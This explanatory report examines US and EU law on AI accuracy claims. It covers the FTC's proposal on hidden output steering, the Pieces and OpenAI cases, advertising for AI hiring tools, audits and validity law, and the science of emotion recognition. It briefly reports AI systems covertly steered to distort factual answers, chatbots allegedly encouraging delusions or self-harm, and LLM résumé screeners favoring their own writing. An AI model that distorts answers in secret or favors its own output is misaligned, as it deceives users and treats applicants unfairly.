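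Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) set out the agency's argument, which runs as follows:

1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can within the limits of technology and resources. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
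2. Customers believe this and rely on the answers, including on medical and financial questions. The FTC cites a figure, taken from a Forbes column on Anthropic research, that more than 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking.
3. A company that secretly trains its system to put some other goal first is not doing what it led customers to expect. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it believes are "historical injustices".
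4. Such steering can therefore mislead a reasonable customer about something important, which is deception under Section 5.
5. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the other goal, but the disclosure must be prominent and lasting enough to change what customers expect. A sentence in the terms of service will not do.
6. Compliance with a state law is no defense. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, it conflicts with the FTC Act and federal law overrides it.

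The FTC excluded ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", that result from technical limits. According to Spencer Fane (2026), the agency also has no concerns about blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. The firm adds that a company could still be guilty of deception if it overstates how rarely its system makes mistakes.

Despite its title, the proposal sets no standard of accuracy. A developer that honestly tries to make its chatbot accurate complies even if the chatbot is wrong 40 percent of the time, while a developer that plans and hides errors may not comply even if its chatbot is wrong only 1 percent of the time. To prove a case against Workado, the FTC could compare an advertised percentage with a test result. Under the proposal, it would have to prove what the developer intended, probably from training records and internal documents.

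The first step of the argument is also open to question. A company that advertises its chatbot as "safe, accurate, and secure" has told customers that accuracy is one of several goals. A reasonable customer might expect such a chatbot to refuse some questions or answer others cautiously. The promise to seek the truth is closer to what the FTC needs, but companies make different promises, and the agency would have to show what each company's customers understood.

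### What the critics said

Comments closed on 31 July. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, agreed that Section 5 covers AI and supported applying it to express claims that could be proven false, as in the accuracy cases. The law firm ZwillGen argued in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them. The International Center for Law & Economics asked for substantial revision because the agency had given a few simple examples but had not otherwise explained which practices would break the law. This matters in practice because nearly every developer trains its models to balance accuracy against safety and helpfulness, and the FTC did not define when that training becomes illegal steering.

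Three advocacy groups argued in a joint comment published by EFF (2026) that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. They also feared that vague terms would let officials informally pressure developers. The ACLU (2026) took the more limited position that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting only misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

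That reply works well for a company that lies about its design. It works less well if the agency first has to decide which answers are ideological, because officials would then be choosing between views on disputed subjects. Ferguson himself raised similar concerns in the Rytr case, warning of the danger to free speech and writing that Congress had not given the FTC the power to regulate AI. He could fairly distinguish the two cases, since he has always supported action against false claims about AI products. But an implied promise of objectivity is much vaguer than a claim that a product can replace a lawyer.

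The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Correcting bias often makes a system more accurate. A polygenic score built on data from Europeans misstates the risk of many other customers, and a company that adjusts the weights for those customers reduces the error. But if a company's predictions are already equally accurate for two groups, raising one group's scores so that the same share of each group passes makes the predictions less accurate. The FTC's theory fits only a company that makes the second kind of change and hides it.

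### Colorado and the question of preemption

The FTC's main example of a state law that might require hidden changes was Colorado's. The original Colorado act required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to decisions disfavoring certain groups. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. In May the legislature repealed and replaced it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the rules at the center of the federal complaint were already gone when the FTC published its proposal.

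The FTC acknowledged the change but wrote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because companies might still be liable for discrimination resulting from their customers' use of an AI product. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires disclosures about automated decisions and gives consumers new rights, and a company that breaks it could pay up to $20,000 per violation.

Nothing in the FTC Act expressly overrides state law, so the agency relies on implied preemption, under which a state law gives way if it conflicts with a federal one. TechFreedom (2026) argued in a March letter, before the proposal appeared, that state laws on deceptive practices are valid unless they cannot stand alongside federal law. The FTC's fifth step makes such a conflict hard to find, because a company that changes its outputs to comply with Colorado's law and clearly tells its customers has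 obeyed both that law and the FTC Act. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) likewise treats disclosure as a way to satisfy both.

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC could fall back on arguing that a law like Colorado's is an obstacle to the purpose of the FTC Act because it pushes companies toward changes that are difficult to disclose fully. In a joint comment that EFF published, three groups argued that the proposal exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5 and that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

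The comment period for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had closed, but the agency had not published a final version by October 2026. No court has ruled on the proposal's theory of preemption.

### Texas and a one-in-100,000 error rate

States can also enforce their own consumer protection laws, as California did alongside the FTC in the case against CRI Genetics. In September 2024 Texas used its law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and that the company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

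Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. To use that figure, a hospital would need to know what Pieces was counting. If the rate is per 100,000 summaries, the company's 5.4 million summaries would contain at most about 54 severe errors. If it is per 100,000 sentences, and a summary has 20 sentences, the total could be as high as about 1,080. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe and who looks for them.

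Such a low rate also takes a lot of work to verify. A company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before it could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking them all would take 25,000 hours. A company could reasonably use software for part of the checking, but someone would then have to measure how many errors the software missed.

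Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that his investigation had found Pieces's figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, an agreement in which a company promises to follow stated terms. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court decided whether the figure was right, and Paxton's finding that the figures were "likely" inaccurate is weaker than the published test results that the FTC had against Workado.

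The Texas settlement requires Pieces to define its metrics clearly and conspicuously in its advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. The FTC had refused to require independent testing from Workado. Hospitals can read Pieces's definitions before buying, though a definition alone does not show that a figure is correct. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can cancel it after one if Pieces asks.

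The FTC's preemption theory would not affect a case like this, because Texas asked Pieces to describe its product honestly, and the company could do that without changing any summaries.

### The suits against OpenAI

The states' latest cases involve a much broader claim. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

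To win on deception, the states will have to show what OpenAI promised and what a reasonable parent would have taken it to mean. "Safe" is harder to test than "98 percent accurate". A company might call a chatbot safe if it gives one dangerous answer in every million conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day, that is about 100 dangerous answers a day. The average also doesn't show who receives them, and a chatbot that is harmless to most adults could be much riskier for a suicidal teenager. A fair test would report results separately for children and for users in distress, much as NIST reports face recognition errors by sex and region of birth.

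Under the FTC's distinction in the Rytr case, the claim that ChatGPT was safe is OpenAI's statement about its own product, so the states do not need to show that OpenAI knew how any particular user would behave. If the states win, a court could order changes to how ChatGPT answers children. This would alter the model's outputs, but OpenAI could announce the changes, and the FTC's proposal concerns hidden ones.

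OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. "Industry-leading" is a comparison with competitors, like CRI's claim to sell the most accurate ancestry tests. If a court or agency treats it as more than puffery, OpenAI will need evidence of how both its own protections and its rivals' perform.

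## Hiring screens: the HireVue and Aon complaints and New York City's audit law

Employers buy AI hiring tools and use them on applicants, who rarely see the advertising, the evidence or their own scores. Two advocacy groups have complained to the FTC about companies that sell these tools, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) about HireVue in 2019 and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) about Aon in 2024. The FTC has announced no case against either company. Most US law on hiring tests is discrimination law, under which employers usually don't have to show that a test is valid unless it produces unequal results.

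### HireVue and the face

HireVue sells software that records applicants answering interview questions and scores the recordings. It had more than 700 corporate customers at the time of the complaint, according to LexBlog. The company claimed its tools could measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes", according to a later summary by EPIC (2021). EPIC alleged that HireVue collected thousands of biometric data points on candidates and fed them into secret algorithms that determined each person's "employability", Bloomberg Law reported.

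The claims raise the same three questions as the hypothetical interview software that gives credit for smiling. Psychologists disagree about whether facial movements reveal anything like emotional intelligence.

EPIC's complaint of 6 November 2019 concentrated on other points. When announcing it, EPIC (2019) charged that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition and fell short of two sets of AI principles, one of them from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. According to a copy of the complaint's text at the AI Incident Database, HireVue had said that it "does not use facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity ...". EPIC alleged that the company had no reasonable basis for this claim.

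This charge was difficult to prove. "Facial recognition" often means identifying a person, and HireVue was analysing expressions, so its statement could be literally true. An applicant might still have taken it to mean that no software was studying her face. The AI principles are not US law, so the FTC could act on a breach only if it was also unfair or deceptive. Demanding the studies behind the "emotional intelligence" claim would have fitted the substantiation rule better. The FTC later relied on a lack of evidence in its case against DoNotPay.

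EPIC asked the agency to investigate, restrict further use of the technology and make HireVue disclose more about its algorithms. On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company had dropped the feature in March 2020. HireVue said that software for analysing language had improved so much that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value to the assessments".

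That explanation concerns incremental validity, or how much adding a new kind of data improves a prediction. Suppose an employer can predict job performance equally well from a transcript alone and from a transcript plus a video of the face. The face may carry no information about performance, or only information that the words already provide. Either way, the employer has no reason to collect it. HireVue's finding was therefore a good reason to drop the feature, but it does not establish how well the remaining words-based score predicted performance. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) noted that the company was still using applicants' intonation and behavior.

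HireVue released an outside audit with the announcement. RecruitingDaily's *HCM Talent Technology Roundup Jan 22, 2021* (2021) reported that the audit showed HireVue's assessments "work as advertised" in terms of fairness and bias. The auditor, ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, examined one assessment for early-career applicants. A buyer who read only "work as advertised" could easily have thought the audit found that the scores predicted performance.

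### Aon and "no adverse impact"

Aon, a large consulting and insurance company, sells employers several online assessments. ADEPT-15 is a personality test. vidAssess-AI scores video interviews, using AI to pick out remarks that correspond to the ADEPT-15 traits. gridChallenge is a game that tests cognitive ability. In a May 2024 complaint to the FTC, *In re Aon Consulting*, the ACLU accused the company of marketing these assessments deceptively. According to the complaint, Aon advertised them as "bias-free" and said they could "improve diversity".

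The ACLU argued, in part, that ADEPT-15 measures characteristics that most jobs do not require and that some disabilities affect, so an autistic applicant might get a low score for reasons unrelated to the work. vidAssess-AI would have the same problem because it assesses the same traits from what applicants say.

Legal Dive reported that in Aon's own study of gridChallenge, Asian, Black, Hispanic and multiracial test-takers scored lower on average than white test-takers, and the gap was largest for Black test-takers. Aon had claimed that its assessments "have no adverse impact", according to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), which summarizes what is publicly known about each product. In employment law, a screen has an adverse impact if it passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another.

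A gap in average scores does not settle whether there is adverse impact, because that also depends on where each employer sets the pass mark. Suppose that two groups of equal size take a test, their scores follow the usual bell curve, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. The same test produces very different results for different employers:

| Share of all applicants who pass | Pass rate, higher-scoring group | Pass rate, lower-scoring group | Lower rate divided by higher |
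|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 92.5 percent | 87.3 percent | 0.94 |
| 50 percent | 56.0 percent | 44.0 percent | 0.79 |
| 10 percent | 12.7 percent | 7.5 percent | 0.59 |

An employer who rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants would see little difference between the groups, but one who interviews only the top tenth would see a large difference. A seller therefore cannot truthfully promise "no adverse impact" for a test with such a gap unless it also limits how customers use the test. The gap does not show that the test predicts poorly, since an accurate arithmetic test would also show a gap between groups with unequal schooling. But "bias-free" can reasonably mean equal results, among other things, so Aon's claim has the same problem as IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias.

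In 2026 the FTC said it would no longer bring discrimination cases based only on unequal effects, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The agency said such cases exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race. This weakens the ACLU's request that the FTC investigate Aon's tests for discrimination. It does not affect the complaint about Aon's advertising, because a false statement about bias is deceptive whatever the agency's position on liability for unequal effects.

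The ACLU had also helped a biracial autistic applicant file a charge against Aon and the employer with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, according to JD Supra. The applicant had taken ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge. The ACLU stressed that employers are responsible for ensuring their tests do not discriminate, even if a vendor has misled them.

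### What outsiders found when they tried the tools

Few independent researchers have been able to check whether a hiring tool predicts job performance, because employers hold the performance records. Outsiders have usually checked whether a tool gives the same person the same score, which is easier.

In July 2021 MIT Technology Review published *We tested AI interview tools*, in which the reporters Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann advertised a fake office job and applied for it. Schellmann answered questions from MyInterview, a video-interview company, by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics. The software transcribed the German as nonsense English and rated her a 73 percent match for the job. She did the same with Curious Thing, which interviews people by phone, and it scored her English proficiency 6 out of 9.

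Journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster tested Retorio, a Munich company whose software inferred personality from video. An actress gave the same answers in several recordings. Her personality scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and when the journalists added a bookshelf to the background.

Each of these tests involved one or two people, too few to estimate how often the tools go wrong. Even so, a small test can disprove a strong claim. A score for spoken English should drop sharply when the speaker switches to German, but this one stayed at a level an employer might have accepted.

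Schellmann then joined a group of academics for a more systematic study. Rhea, Markey, D'Arinzo and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*, audited Humantic AI and Crystal, which predicted personality from résumés and social media profiles. They submitted real job seekers' profiles in different versions, comparing the scores for a résumé as a PDF and as plain text, and the scores for a résumé and the same person's LinkedIn profile. The GAO had used a similar method when it sent companies two samples of each donor's DNA.

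Crystal frequently gave different scores for the same résumé depending on the file format. Humantic AI repeatedly linked applicants to outside data, often incorrectly. The researchers concluded that neither system was stable enough to count as a valid test. That conclusion does not depend on whether personality predicts success at work, because a score that changes with the file format is invalid either way.

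Test theory quantifies this limit. If two versions of a test correlate at *r*, the test's correlation with job performance cannot be higher than the square root of *r*. If a person's PDF and plain-text scores correlated at only 0.25, for example, the score could correlate with performance at no more than 0.5, and the actual correlation would probably be much lower. A perfectly stable score can still fail to predict performance, as it would if a tool scored people by the length of their surname.

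Those products have probably changed since, and many employers now use large language models to read résumés. Researchers have found new kinds of irrelevant influence on these models' judgments. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had models compare résumés with similar content, some written by people and some by language models. The models tended to favor text they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

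Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on résumés to suggest a different race or sex. The models showed little bias when the instructions were simple. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates. Earlier audits of other systems had instead found a preference for white-associated names. The effect of the added details is a good reason to test a tool with the instructions an employer will actually use.

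Employers often answer that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan tested that safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which 528 people saw a simulated AI's recommendations while choosing among job candidates. When the AI favored one racial group, participants favored the same group up to 90 percent of the time.

These studies all measured stability or bias, not the job performance of the people selected, so they cannot establish that any tool, old or new, picks good employees.

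### How employment law defines validity

The most detailed US standard for that question is nearly fifty years old. In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They recognise three kinds of evidence, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes in the course of attacking them:

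- Criterion-related validity: data showing that the test predicts, or correlates with, important elements of work behavior. An employer might compare call-center workers' test scores with the number of complaints they resolve.
- Content validity: data showing that the test resembles important parts of the job. A typing test for a typist is the obvious case.
- Construct validity: data showing that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well. An interview tool that claims to measure emotional intelligence would need evidence of this kind.

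Criterion-related validity in hiring tests is the closest equivalent to clinical validity in genetic tests. Suppose test scores and later performance correlate at 0.3, both are normally distributed, and the employer hires the better-scoring half of the applicants. About 60 percent of those hired will perform above the average for all applicants, compared with 50 percent if the employer had hired at random. That is a modest but real gain for an employer with thousands of vacancies, but many individual decisions will still be wrong.

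The correlation is hard to measure because employers see job performance only for the people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, the data cover a narrow range of scores, and the correlation is usually weaker than it would be among all applicants. The Guidelines require employers to report any statistical adjustment for this.

An employer does not have to do any of this work in advance, and the Guidelines require no validity study where a test has no adverse impact. The agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rough measure of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In the earlier example, a test that passed half of all applicants would narrowly fail this rule, with a ratio of 0.79.

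The rule follows from the purpose of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which concerns discrimination and not the quality of hiring. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. Congress later wrote this kind of claim, called disparate impact, into the statute. A case has three steps:

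1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

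Validity is considered only at the second step, so a résumé screen that does not predict job performance breaks no rule here if it rejects people of every group at similar rates. Medical device law, by contrast, requires evidence of validity before sale.

### The attack on the Guidelines

In practice, even this limited demand for evidence has weakened. The EEOC has removed its 2022 advice on AI tools and disability law and its 2023 advice on testing AI tools for adverse impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has also eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, who are needed to develop such cases. In September 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close charges that relied only on disparate impact.

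On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It argued mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The office cited *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. It proposed to treat disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures would be presumed job-related.

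The office also objected to the burden of the Guidelines, which list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It argued that employers rarely know whether a practice has adverse impact until they study it, and that nearly every practice affects some group.

Those complaints about cost have some merit, particularly for small employers. The presumption of job-relatedness is harder to defend for AI tools. The office's examples of presumptively valid procedures are background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores. Researchers have studied aptitude tests for decades, but the same presumption would apparently cover a new video-scoring product with no published evidence. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights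 Act should be read to require an answer to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

The opinion does not bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell notes. Workers can still bring disparate-impact suits, according to Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. But the opinion is changing what federal agencies do. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept a requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

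The EEOC's July 2026 agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Labor Department has its own copy of the Guidelines, which the EEOC cannot repeal. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, notes that the White House budget office renewed approval for the record-keeping under the Guidelines on 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion. The approval lasts until June 2029.

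### What *Mobley v. Workday* decides

Private lawsuits may now do more than federal agencies to test these tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

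Workday argued that it was only a software supplier and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that the laws cover an employer's "agents" and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

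The 2024 ruling matters because it lets an applicant sue the vendor, which designed the product and knows how it works. Applicants have no such claim under deception law, since the vendor advertises to employers. But neither ruling decided whether Workday's software treats older applicants worse or whether its recommendations predict performance. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the standard for notifying others who could join an age discrimination case is also low.

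The age claim may never lead to a decision on validity, because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it relies on a reasonable factor other than age, an easier test than business necessity. The Justice Department's opinion expressly excludes age claims, so it does little to help Workday with them. It could matter for Mobley's race claim if the court found its reading of Title VII persuasive.

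### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose that a tool screens 850 applicants for a job:

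| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 100 | 35 | 35 percent | 35 / 35 = 1.00 |
| White | 400 | 120 | 30 percent | 30 / 35 = 0.86 |
| Black | 200 | 48 | 24 percent | 24 / 35 = 0.69 |
| Hispanic | 150 | 36 | 24 percent | 24 / 35 = 0.69 |

The auditor does the same for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women. Two of the ratios in the table are below four-fifths, which would be evidence of adverse impact under the federal Guidelines. The city sets no minimum, so the employer may publish the table and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability, which Mobley and the ACLU's client also cited in their complaints.

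The calculation does not include job performance. If the employer replaced the tool with a lottery that picked 28 percent of applicants at random, every ratio would be close to 1, apart from chance, and the audit results would look excellent. A test of lifting strength for warehouse work might produce a poor ratio for women and still predict very well who can do the job. A "passed" bias audit therefore does not support a vendor's advertising claim that its product works.

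Many tools score people instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can understate the disparity at a selective employer. In the earlier example of two groups with a small gap in average scores, the city's method would produce a ratio of 0.79, but the true ratio would be 0.59 if the employer interviewed only the top tenth.

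Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The low count does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot check. An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to decide that its tool is not covered.

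The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 line to ask about the tools, staff failed to route three-quarters of the calls to the department.

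A complaint system was unlikely to work because an applicant who receives no notice doesn't know that a tool has scored her. The penalties are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

### Colorado, Illinois and California

Three states have adopted wider rules, and most of them concern notice and discrimination.

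| State | In force from | Main duties for employers |
|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights rules | 1 October 2025 | Avoid discrimination through automated systems; keep the related records for four years |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect; do not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected groups; tell workers and applicants about the use of AI |
| Colorado, replacement law of May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclose automated decisions and respect new consumer rights |
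| California, privacy rules | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions | Give notice, explain decisions on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

Illinois made unequal effects from AI a violation of its own civil rights law, so workers there keep that protection despite the change in federal policy. Neither that law nor California's civil rights rules require employers to audit their tools. But California's rules make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant if someone sues, so an employer that expects litigation has a reason to test.

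The California privacy rules come closest to requiring validity. An employer can refuse to let applicants opt out of an automated hiring decision if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the work, and if the tool "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate. A tool that picked applicants at random would fail the requirement that it work, though it would do well in a New York audit. The rules do not specify how an employer should show that a tool works, or require it to publish its evidence.

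## Emotion recognition: the evidence and the European ban at work and in schools

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, even if the seller can show that it is accurate. This goes further than California, which requires that some automated hiring tools work. The ban covers job interviews, so an employer in the EU could not judge how an applicant feels using software like the facial analysis that HireVue dropped. The EU's legislators doubted the science and objected to giving employers and schools this kind of power.

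### From a face to a label

According to EPIC's comments to the Dutch data protection authority, an emotion recognition program usually takes in a video, a voice recording or another signal and extracts features, such as the position of the eyebrows, how wide the eyes are and whether the mouth is open. It then compares those features with a large set of examples that people have labelled with emotions, and reports the emotion whose examples are most similar.

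An emotion recognition system might output "angry, 0.7". At best, the 0.7 estimates the chance that the people who labelled the training examples would have called this face angry. A manager could easily misread it as a 70 percent chance that the employee is angry.

Trained coders can confirm from a recording that a person lowered their eyebrows, but this does not establish whether inferring anger from the movement is valid.

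### How often angry people scowl

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of more than 1,000 studies by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But by Barrett's summary, people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry. The rest of the time they might cry, smile or keep a straight face. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

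The reviewers asked how reliably an emotion produces an expression, how specific the expression is to that emotion, and whether the pattern generalises across cultures and situations. Both missed emotions and false reports matter to an employer. Suppose a camera detects scowls perfectly, and a call-center worker is angry in 50 of 1,000 recorded moments. She scowls in 30 percent of the angry moments, which is 15, and in 5 percent of the other 950, which is about 48. If the software reports every scowl as anger, about 24 percent of its reports are correct, and it misses 35 of the 50 angry moments.

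In this example, she is six times as likely to scowl when she is angry as when she is not. That likelihood ratio of 6 is higher than those of many genetic variants, and a link that strong would easily meet the FDA's 2017 minimum for consumer genetic reports. Even so, a scowl gives a supervisor little reason to conclude that she is angry now.

Facial expressions of an emotion vary even when people are trying to show it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

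### Context, extra signals and group averages

Defenders of emotion recognition reply that nobody reads a face in isolation. The study of actors supports them, since observers judged the same photographs differently when they also knew the scenario. Software could interpret a worker's scowl better if it also had data showing that a caller had just insulted her. But analysing the conversation as well as the face would make the software more intrusive, and much of its accuracy might come from the insult rather than the scowl.

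A second reply is that software can combine several signals. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) argues that people express emotions through coordinated movements of the whole body, and that research has relied too much on a few standard faces. Suppose a tense voice is three times as common when the call-center worker is angry. If the voice and the scowl are independent signals, their likelihood ratios multiply to 18, and the chance that she is angry rises from 24 to about 49 percent. The increase will be smaller if the two signals share other causes, since someone concentrating on a difficult call may both scowl and sound tense.

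The best evidence for defenders of emotion recognition concerns averages. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The average expressions for a video very accurately predicted the average feelings it produced, and facial movements largely had the same meaning across cultures, but individuals varied widely.

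Averaging explains how both findings can be true. If one viewer's smile correlates at only 0.3 with how amusing a video is, the average smile of 100 viewers will correlate at about 0.95, provided the differences between viewers are random:

√(100 × 0.3² / (1 + 99 × 0.3²)) ≈ 0.95

Cameras in a test screening could help a film studio learn whether audiences enjoy a trailer, but a correlation of 0.3 gives a manager little information about how one employee feels.

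### Who decides the right answer

Emotion classifiers have no reference standard comparable to DNA sequencing. Developers usually train and test them on images labelled by observers or on photographs of people asked to pose an emotion. Several observers may agree that a face looks angry when the person is only squinting at the sun, so consistent labels can still be wrong.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, attribute much of the confusion to researchers having conflated three questions: which expressions people produce when they feel something, how accurately observers infer the feeling from the expression, and how observers respond to the expression's appearance, whatever the person feels. A photograph of a posed scowl can help answer the third question, but it cannot establish how well anyone reads anger, because the actor may not have felt any.

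Using observers' labels also limits what an accuracy figure means. Suppose a program chooses between "angry" and "not angry" and agrees with observers 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that the observers' labels match what people report feeling 60 percent of the time. If the program's disagreements with the observers are unrelated to the observers' mistakes, it matches the reported feeling in 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59 percent of cases. Its seller could still truthfully advertise 95 percent agreement with human observers.

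Newer AI models can label posed photographs about as well as people do, but better labelling cannot solve the problem. A model that always agreed with the observers would raise the figure in the example only from 59 to 60 percent. Better evidence would come from recording people in real situations and asking them how they felt, although they may not recognise their feelings or may hide them, especially from an employer.

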